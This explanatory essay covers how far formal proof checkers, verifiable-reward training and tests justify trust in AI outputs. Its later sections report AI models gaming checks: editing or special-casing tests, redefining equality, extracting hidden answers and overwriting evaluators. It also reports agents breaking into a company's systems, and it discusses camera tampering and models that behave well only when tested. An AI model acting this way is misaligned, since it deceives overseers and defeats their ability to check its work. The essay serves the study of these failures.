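The checkers worked on an exported file, not on Alpöge's source code. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for a much smaller Lean project, warns that malicious code anywhere in such a project can destroy files or spoil the verification. Nobody had read Alpöge's 17 million lines to rule this out. The exported file contains only proof terms, so hidden code cannot run when it is checked.

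Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at about zero, and it is hard to find a reason to disagree. A mistake in Mathlib's definition would mean that Alpöge had proved something other than the Riemann Hypothesis, even if every checker worked perfectly. Understanding AI therefore goes slightly too far in writing that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. But experts had examined the definition, and verification in Lean let them concentrate on it and leave checking the proof to machines.

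### A proof that nobody yet understands

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was pleased that the problem had been solved but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says that the Lean code compiles but contains a good deal of obvious rubbish. News reports repeated his remark that a written version would fill 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that mathematicians could reduce the argument to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it, because only understanding would let mathematicians build new theories on it.

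Alpöge's readers know that the theorem is true but can't explain why. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been attempting another proof without AI, and mathematicians are still working through his draft of more than 900 pages. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. The draft may well contain ideas that people can follow, but nobody can yet say whether it is right.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, telling the BBC that "the rules of the prize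 were drawn up in a pre-AI era." General acceptance used to mean that enough experts had read an argument and found no mistake. Here experts accept the theorem because of the checkers, and it is unclear whether that fits the purpose of the rule.

### When the formal proof is not the written one

Alpöge's proof had no paper for the Lean code to match. In September 2026, OpenAI took the more usual route of publishing a paper with Lean code when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of liquids and gases. The paper argues that a solution can *blow up*, meaning that a smooth flow stops being smooth after a finite time, in a forced version of the problem, where an outside force also acts on the fluid. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

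*Formalisation* is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language that a proof checker can read, and *autoformalisation* is formalisation by an AI system. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. The first is to produce some Lean proof of a theorem, given a correct translation of the theorem and an informal proof. The second is to translate the entire text, so that each definition, lemma and argument in Lean matches its counterpart in the original. When Lean accepts a proof, this shows success only at the first task.

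Their simplest example is the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, this false proof:

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are non-negative

The model was asked to write a false argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The argument factorises *p*(*x*) incorrectly, since its product is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The reason that follows is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), a square multiplied by a factor that is not negative when *x* is at least −1. The model used this factorisation instead and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that the proof had passed might conclude that Lean had confirmed the argument they submitted.

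Translation into Lean can also replace a correct argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a valid proof that the trace of *A*² is never negative, where *A* is a symmetric table of real numbers and the trace is the sum along the diagonal. Their proof first changes coordinates so that all entries off the diagonal become zero. The Lean version skips this step and uses symmetry directly to show that the trace equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*, so Lean checked a correct proof but not the original one.

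OpenAI's paper contains a more serious case. Lemma 8.6 concerns a function *F* on a square that wraps around at its edges. The lemma finds a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*, and limits how sharply this second function can vary. Write ‖*G*‖ with a subscript *r* for the largest size that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then give these bounds for every *m*:

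- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The constants *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ do not depend on *F*. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F* to control the same derivatives of the solution.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each frequency *k*, where *k* is a pair of whole numbers. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most about 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by up to |*k*|^*m*, and undoing the rate of change can multiply it by another |*k*|, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. The number of frequencies at a given distance from zero grows in proportion to that distance, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing auxiliary result that works with 1/|*k*|⁴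 instead, so it needs *m* + 5 derivatives.

By this reasoning, the paper's bound seems to be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the Lean code proves something else, so the reason to believe the bound is the written argument, which somebody has to read. They found a larger mismatch in a later bound on a pressure term. The paper states this bound using one quantity, whereas the Lean version also depends on a second and is proved by a different argument, so neither bound can easily replace the other.

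These mismatches don't cast doubt on the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean code that compiles shows the theorem is correct. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up can ignore the mismatches, provided that the formal theorem matches OpenAI's description of it. But mathematicians often reuse lemmas from other papers, and anyone who reused the four-derivative bound because of OpenAI's Lean code would be relying on a check that nobody had made. Large releases, such as OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026, increase this risk.

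The paper also announces a theorem about the limits of faithful translation in general. Ordinary mathematical prose is often ambiguous, so a translator has to decide what each sentence means. Bastounis and colleagues rank the difficulty of this problem by the *Solvability Complexity Index*, the number of nested limits an algorithm needs to reach the answer. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, has an index of 1. No algorithm can solve it outright, but one can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" from then on. The answers eventually settle on the right one, but an observer who keeps getting "no" never knows whether it is final. Deciding whether a program stops on every possible input requires two limits. According to the theorem, no finite number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical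 text.

A result of this kind applies to a single procedure that must work for all texts, including those whose ambiguities depend on arbitrarily hard mathematics. For example, a reader might settle what a sentence means by working out which of its two readings is true, which could be as hard as any open problem. A particular paper may still be translatable, just as programmers can tell that a program that only prints one word will stop, despite the halting problem. Authors can also remove an ambiguity by explaining what they meant. The mismatches in OpenAI's code are therefore better evidence than the theorem about how far to trust autoformalisation today.

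People can look for mismatches without solving the general problem. GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in under four minutes, though Bastounis and colleagues had already told it that they were worried about Lemma 8.6. In *Unit*, Coquand (2026) suggests using the checker itself. Unit, a small proof checker, reports which definitions it had to open while checking each part of a proof. A mathematician writes out the informal proof in detail, notes where a reader would need to recall a definition, and compares these notes with the report. If the checker opened a definition that the text gives no reason to open, the informal and formal arguments may differ. Coquand acknowledges that the arguments could differ or the statement could be mistranslated even when the notes match the report, so people still have to judge whether the two proofs correspond.

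### Trusting the checker

A proof that passes can be irrelevant if the statement was translated wrongly, and a bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof pass. Kernels have to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, and they take shortcuts to do it quickly. If a shortcut treated different expressions as equal, someone might use it to prove that 0 equals 1, and then anything else. Lean's kernel has had bugs, and its developers fixed some as recently as July 2026. Proof terms are ordinary data, so people can recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel.

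The main protection is to have several kernels. Lean (2026), a presentation by the project, lists the official one in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. A public site hosts them, and anyone can submit another. When two kernels give different results for a proof, at least one of them has a fault or a limitation that its developers might not have noticed otherwise. In a small example from the Riemann Hypothesis, lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, at first failed to finish checking five of the 175,187 files. The cause was a cap on computation steps, and the files passed once Sutherland raised it.

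A second kernel adds little if it shares the first one's errors. Programmers who work separately and in different languages are unlikely to make the same mistake. But all these kernels implement the same logical system, so if that system contained a contradiction, every kernel could follow the rules correctly and still accept a false theorem.

A proof about the checker can deal with this problem. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that one advantage of writing a kernel in Lean is that Lean can also be used to prove things about the kernel. The checkers con-leche and con-ron, which both accepted Alpöge's proof, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. A contradiction in set theory would cast doubt on much more of mathematics than this one proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

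The guarantee has small gaps. A proof about a checker must itself be checked, so some checker has to be trusted without such a proof. The proof also covers the program as written but not the processor that runs it, which is one reason it helps that dozens of people used their own machines. Finally, the guarantee rules out accepting a false theorem but doesn't require the program to accept valid proofs, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. This last gap is harmless for mathematicians who want to know whether to believe an accepted proof.

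Another response is to make checkers simpler. Coquand argues that much of the complexity of proof assistants exists to save people from typing what software can infer. If machines write the formal text, that reason is no longer decisive, and a plainer system becomes practical. One such system, Unit, omits most of the usual conveniences, but Coquand has used it to check more than 30,000 definitions and theorems, in a set of developments that each take less than a minute to check. Unit hasn't been proved correct yet, so its advantage for now is that a person can more easily see what it does.

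### Programs that come with proofs

De Moura was first interested in software. Before Lean, he created Z3, an automatic solver that helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects in its programs. Z3 was less suited to proving an entire program correct, because small changes to the code could break the proofs. In Lean, programmers write the code and the proofs in one language, which removes one step where the code could be mistranslated.

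The main example in de Moura's talk *Lean* (March 2026) is zlib, a widely used data compression library. A general-purpose AI system with no special training in theorem proving converted it from the programming language C to Lean. The Lean version passed the library's test suite, and the system then proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura said that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

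Bugs nevertheless came to light in April 2026, outside what the proofs covered. To see how that can happen, consider what "correct" might mean for a compression program. The natural requirement is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every *x*

This guarantee is useful, but a program that left its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The requirement also covers only files the program itself compressed, so it doesn't specify what happens when someone supplies a damaged or malicious file. It sets no limit on the program's memory use. A proof about the compression code also assumes that the underlying software, which runs the code and reads files from the disk, works correctly.

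Developers can add requirements for malicious files or memory use, but they have to think of them first. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and experts had agreed on its formal version before any proof existed. Software developers seldom have this advantage. If an AI system writes the program, specification and proof together, it may choose a specification that its program happens to meet, and Lean will accept the proof. People can prevent this by writing the specification before they see the program, or at least by carefully reading the AI's specification, which is usually far shorter than the code and proofs.

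Trying to prove that code meets a specification can also expose a mistake in the specification. An attempt to prove in Lean that `abs` never returns a negative number for 32-bit integers will fail at −2,147,483,648, because the claim is false for that value. A programmer could then prove the claim for all the other values, but learning about the exception may be more useful to them than the proof.

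### From the theorem to the model

A formal proof is both a written argument and the ground for its conclusion. A kernel that accepts the proof has checked the claim, as formally stated, and every step of the formal argument. It has not checked any English text that comes with the proof, as the cubic example shows, and its check won't automatically cover the readable version of the Riemann proof that Alpöge hopes to write.

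The kernel also doesn't examine how a model found the proof. Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of transformations in the argument especially impressed Alpöge. Claude may have derived that length from a deeper understanding, or it may have tried many lengths and kept the one that worked. The proof terms could be the same in either case. Mathematicians who want to know how a model comes up with such ideas would have to study the model.

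An accepted proof also establishes little about the model's dispositions. It shows that Claude, working with an expert, can contribute to mathematics of this difficulty, but not how often its unchecked claims are right. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* gives an example from outside mathematics. When asked how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, Claude put the chance at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. This may have been an older version than the one Alpöge used, and unlikely things sometimes happen. But no kernel could have checked the forecast, and anyone who trusted it because Claude is good at proofs would have been misled.

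## Training a model against checks

A proof checker's verdict covers only one proof. Developers can also train a model on many thousands of verdicts, hoping it will be right more often even when nobody checks. *Training on verifiable rewards*, which is reinforcement learning with rewards based on an automatic check of the model's output, has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. Whether it justifies any trust in unchecked answers depends on what the models learn from it.

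### One round of training

Suppose a training question asks which 32-bit integer Java's `abs` turns into a negative number. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, one round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the question, say eight.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the stored one, −2,147,483,648, and gives it a score of 1 or 0. Suppose two answers are right.
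3. Software subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary and is 0.43 here. Each right answer ends up with +1.73 and each wrong one with −0.58.
4. Software adjusts the weights to make the right answers, including the reasoning that came before them, slightly more probable, and the wrong ones slightly less.

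The same happens with thousands of other questions. If all eight answers get the same score, the weights don't change, because no answer is better than the average.

The checker's mistakes affect the weights too. An answer of "−2³¹" is also correct, but a checker that only compares text would score it 0, and training would make it less probable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four set-ups of common mathematics checkers. The set-ups accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of correct answers that had been rewritten in an exactly equivalent form.

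After training, the model runs without the checker, and only the changes in its weights remain. The two sides of the debate therefore overlap. Anyone who relies on the model's unchecked answers relies on an internal process that external checks helped to select, and an internal readout would examine that process. But the checks may have favoured any of several processes. For the `abs` question, they would reward a model for working out the overflow, memorising this one number, or naming the lowest integer whenever asked about Java. Only working out the overflow would help much with an unfamiliar function.

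### New abilities or more reliable old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on verifiable rewards with the base models they were trained from. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5 per cent but a pass@128 of almost 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 80 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 40 per cent, but pass@128 falls to 50 per cent.

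Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training on the output of a stronger model widened that range.

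A base model might reach some right answers by luck. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

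Another language model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues confirmed only some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses by hand and found few. They examined 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one sound argument for 24. But they checked only six such problems from AIME, where lucky guesses matter more, and found a sound argument for five.

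Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20 per cent of its attempts, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 per cent. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average score is 0.42. Correct reasoning scores 0.48 above that average and flawed reasoning 0.12 below it, so training will make correct reasoning more common, even though 57 per cent of the rewarded answers come from flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training would then strengthen flawed reasoning.

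The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion to that of Yue and colleagues. But both sides agree that training improves pass@1, which is the measure that matters to someone who asks a model one question and gets one answer. Higher values of *k* matter to people who can generate many answers and check them all. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva, which is more worrying for anyone relying on unchecked answers. They suggest this is because the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics problems and answers in other forms.

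### Rewards from a coin toss

A model's score can rise during training even if it learned nothing from the checks. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model got 49.4 per cent of the MATH-500 test problems right.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
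|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss rarely helped models from families other than Qwen, such as Llama and OLMo2, and made some of them worse. On the 2025 AIME problems, which postdate the models' training data, rewarding right answers was clearly best for the Qwen model. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

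Shao, Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on the Qwen model's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it often does even though it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they attribute this increase to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen what a model already tends to do.

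Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given 60 per cent of each one's text, while a Llama model managed 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model is highly sensitive to prompt format, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose reported scores they compare with official or standardised results. Part of the gain might therefore come only from overcoming a badly worded prompt.

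Memory of the test can't explain every effect of training with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, so there were no real problems to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. So training can strengthen behaviour that the prompt brings out, even when the reward contains no information.

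Random rewards are useful as a control, like the networks with random weights that researchers use to test interpretability methods. To show that a model learned something from checks, developers would need to compare training on checks with training on random rewards, using more than one family of models and questions written after the models were trained.

### What a reward for the answer leaves out

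Because the reward depends only on the answer, training does not directly encourage reasoning that the model uses or that others can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning before and after. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether another model, given the reasoning, reached the same answer with and without the question.

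Accuracy generally improved, but the model depended less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for the other model in 17. In tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, and a user who read the reasoning would learn little about the answer.

Simple changes to training helped. Yu and colleagues took eight of the worst tasks and first trained the model on 64 examples of reasoning by a stronger model. During the reward training that followed, the share of reasoning that was sufficient rose to about 65 per cent, whereas without the examples it fell below 10 per cent. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both measures without reducing accuracy. The model could have learned to make its reasoning look sufficient by copying the question into it, but the improvement remained when the researchers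 removed such copies and measured again.

Most proofs have no final answer to compare with a correct one, so training can't rely on rewarding correct answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The model's reward was larger the closer its score came to theirs.

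This model, the verifier, could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but reporting a flaw that did not exist. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. After the team added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

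The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76 per cent of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the rest. A model that wrote a worthless proof could receive a reward of 0.24 if it correctly identified the flaws, but nothing if it rated the proof perfect. Using a large amount of computation, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are good external evidence of the model's ability.

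The verifier is less clearly an external check. People supplied its first labels, but in the last two rounds of training, the labels came entirely from repeated checks by the team's own models. The finished model also writes the proofs it checks. If a proof passes 64 separate checks, an accidental oversight is unlikely, but the model could have missed the same error every time. An advantage over Lean's kernel is that the verifier checks the argument a mathematician will read, so nobody has to translate it first.

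### Why training finds a check's mistakes

*Reward hacking* means satisfying a check without doing what the check was meant to test. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and one in 1,000 of the model's answers contains it. This flaw would be hard to detect in an audit of the model's output, since it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false-acceptance rate. But the same phrase earns the reward on every question, whereas the right answer differs from question to question. If each round of training doubled the odds that an answer contained the phrase, it would appear in about half of the answers after ten rounds and in 97 per cent after fifteen.

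Random errors do much less damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent when all the verdicts were correct. This checker accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so a pass is weak evidence that a particular answer is right, multiplying the odds by only 1.5. Training can still work because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions. When researchers reversed half of the verdicts, the verdicts carried no information and the model did not learn. Some models tolerate less noise. A Llama model's performance collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts.

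In another experiment, on an arithmetic task, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent for one trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. They caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly for mathematics.

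### Measuring reward hacking

Cheating is hard to count because a program that passes by a trick gets the same test result as a correct one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making the tests contradict the task. If the task is to write the absolute value function `abs`, for instance, a changed test might require `abs(-5)` to return 6. The instructions tell the model to follow the task description, report faulty tests and not modify them. A correct program fails the changed tests, so any pass means the model violated the instructions.

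The researchers changed tests in two established collections of programming tasks. When the tasks were realistic repairs to large programs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of those with one altered test and 54 per cent of those with two tests that contradicted each other. On short programming exercises with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the value it required, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

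On exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the loosest instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest, so a single cheating rate is weak evidence about a model's general disposition. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating came from training on verifiable rewards.

METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The model cheated more often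 than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do, and excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the most informative long tasks. Cheating can also do harm beyond distorting a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

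### Stronger, hidden and unused checks

One response is to strengthen the checks. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining an AI judge on phrases that had fooled it reduced the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. Proof checkers are harder to exploit, although a model can still take advantage of a badly written statement. An audit of five collections of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true.

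Developers can also hide the tests from the model. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, this reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made models worse at the ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance but still allowed some cheating. In METR's experience, a capable model may find hidden material anyway. During training, the model can also learn what a hidden test accepts from the reward it receives for each attempt. A simpler measure, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help, reduced its cheating rate on contradictory repair tasks from 54 to 9 per cent.

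A check that plays no part in training can show whether a rising reward reflects real improvement. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model learned to list the expected labels in logic puzzles instead of finding the rule behind them. By comparing its reward with a stricter check, the researchers could see that the reward began to diverge from true performance after about 250 training steps. Such a check gradually becomes less useful if developers keep changing the training until the model passes it.

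Evidence from a model's reasoning text or activations can lose its value in the same way. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their chains of thought, because such training might teach them to conceal their intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Using internal evidence in training can still help. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and did so in 99.9 per cent of its attempts. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on it. The cheating rate fell to 24.9 per cent, and the share of programming problems the model solved correctly rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. The rise in correct solutions is better evidence of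 improvement than a lower score on that direction, which would have been weak evidence alone because the training rewarded it.

For the same reason, trust in a trained model's unchecked answers should be based on how it performs on questions kept out of its training. Suppose developers set aside 500 questions drawn at random from those that users ask, and the model gets 480 right. Users then have reason to expect about 96 per cent of its answers to similar questions to be right, including those nobody checks. They can infer little from that figure about its accuracy on another subject, or on a kind of question that was rare in the sample. This test also requires someone who can establish the right answers to all 500 questions.

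## Claims that external checks cannot reach

Developers can't set aside 500 questions with known answers if nobody can establish the answers. Sometimes people could learn the answer only when it is too late, for example by carrying out a plan to see whether it is safe. Other questions are about the model itself, such as whether it is trying to mislead its users, and people can't answer those directly by measuring the outside world. People who think external checks are not enough rely mainly on cases like these.

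### A diamond and a camera

The best-known example is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Another part searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

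The search might find a sequence after which a thief has the diamond but a tampered camera still shows it on its pedestal. People would approve of this footage, but the predictor presumably had to represent the tampering to predict that the camera would show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They agree that more cameras would help, but they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a powerful search can fool.

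They consider adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag.
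- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator differ only when a person would be fooled, and the training scenes exclude such cases. If people label 10,000 scenes correctly, both reporters match every label. If a trick makes people mislabel 20 of those scenes, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,980, so training would favour the simulator. Similarly, the probes learned the opinion of a character called Alice instead of whether a film review was positive.

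A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage and actions are the same, whatever is really happening. One proposed remedy is therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without tracking the diamond.

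These arguments show that training on easy questions might produce the wrong reporter, but not how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they are looking for a method that works even in the worst case. A more optimistic reader could reply that the predictor may store the diamond's location in a simple form, whereas simulating a person requires a model of human judgement. Experimenters could test which reporter they have by staging thefts that fool the people who label the scenes but not the experimenters themselves, though this only works for tricks the experimenters can think of.

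### Two models with the same test record

Tests of a model's dispositions have a similar weakness, because a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this argument. An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how a model behaves in every possible conversation. An *evaluation regime* is a testing procedure that observes only a finite number of conversations. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested, even just the format of the prompt. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if every possible test record has the same probability under both.

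The main result assumes that:

1. evaluators observe only a finite set of conversations
2. the model's behaviour can depend on a signal associated with testing
3. two hypotheses exist that agree in every tested conversation but differ in others.

Therefore, no analysis of the test record can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is short because assuming that such a pair exists almost assumes the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, so its practical importance depends on whether real models fit the assumptions.

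One example is a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without falling into lava. In the tests, every layout had a bridge with visible guardrails. An agent that always stayed on the safe path failed in 0.009 per cent of 100,000 runs, and one that took a risky short cut when it saw few guardrails failed in 0.008 per cent. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent.

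Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model with 3 billion weights to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. After about 1,500 examples, the model made no mistakes on new prompts. With reworded instructions, however, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of the cases. So ordinary training can give a model two modes of behaviour, but this experiment is weak evidence that a model would develop them without examples of both. Evaluators who varied their wording would also have noticed that something was wrong with this model.

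A further result limits how much an evaluation-aware model's behaviour can change. Let *V* be the largest possible difference between the probability of some behaviour in tests and its probability in real use. Let *I* be the amount of information the model's input gives about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units and treating both as equally likely beforehand. Then:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

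If *I* is 0.005, *V* is at most 0.1, so something the model does in 2 per cent of tests would happen in at most 12 per cent of real uses. Evaluators can therefore make a test more informative by making it harder to recognise. But they may overlook cues that the model uses, and the most important situations are often hard to imitate. For example, evaluators can't give a model control of a real bank's payments to see whether it would misuse that control.

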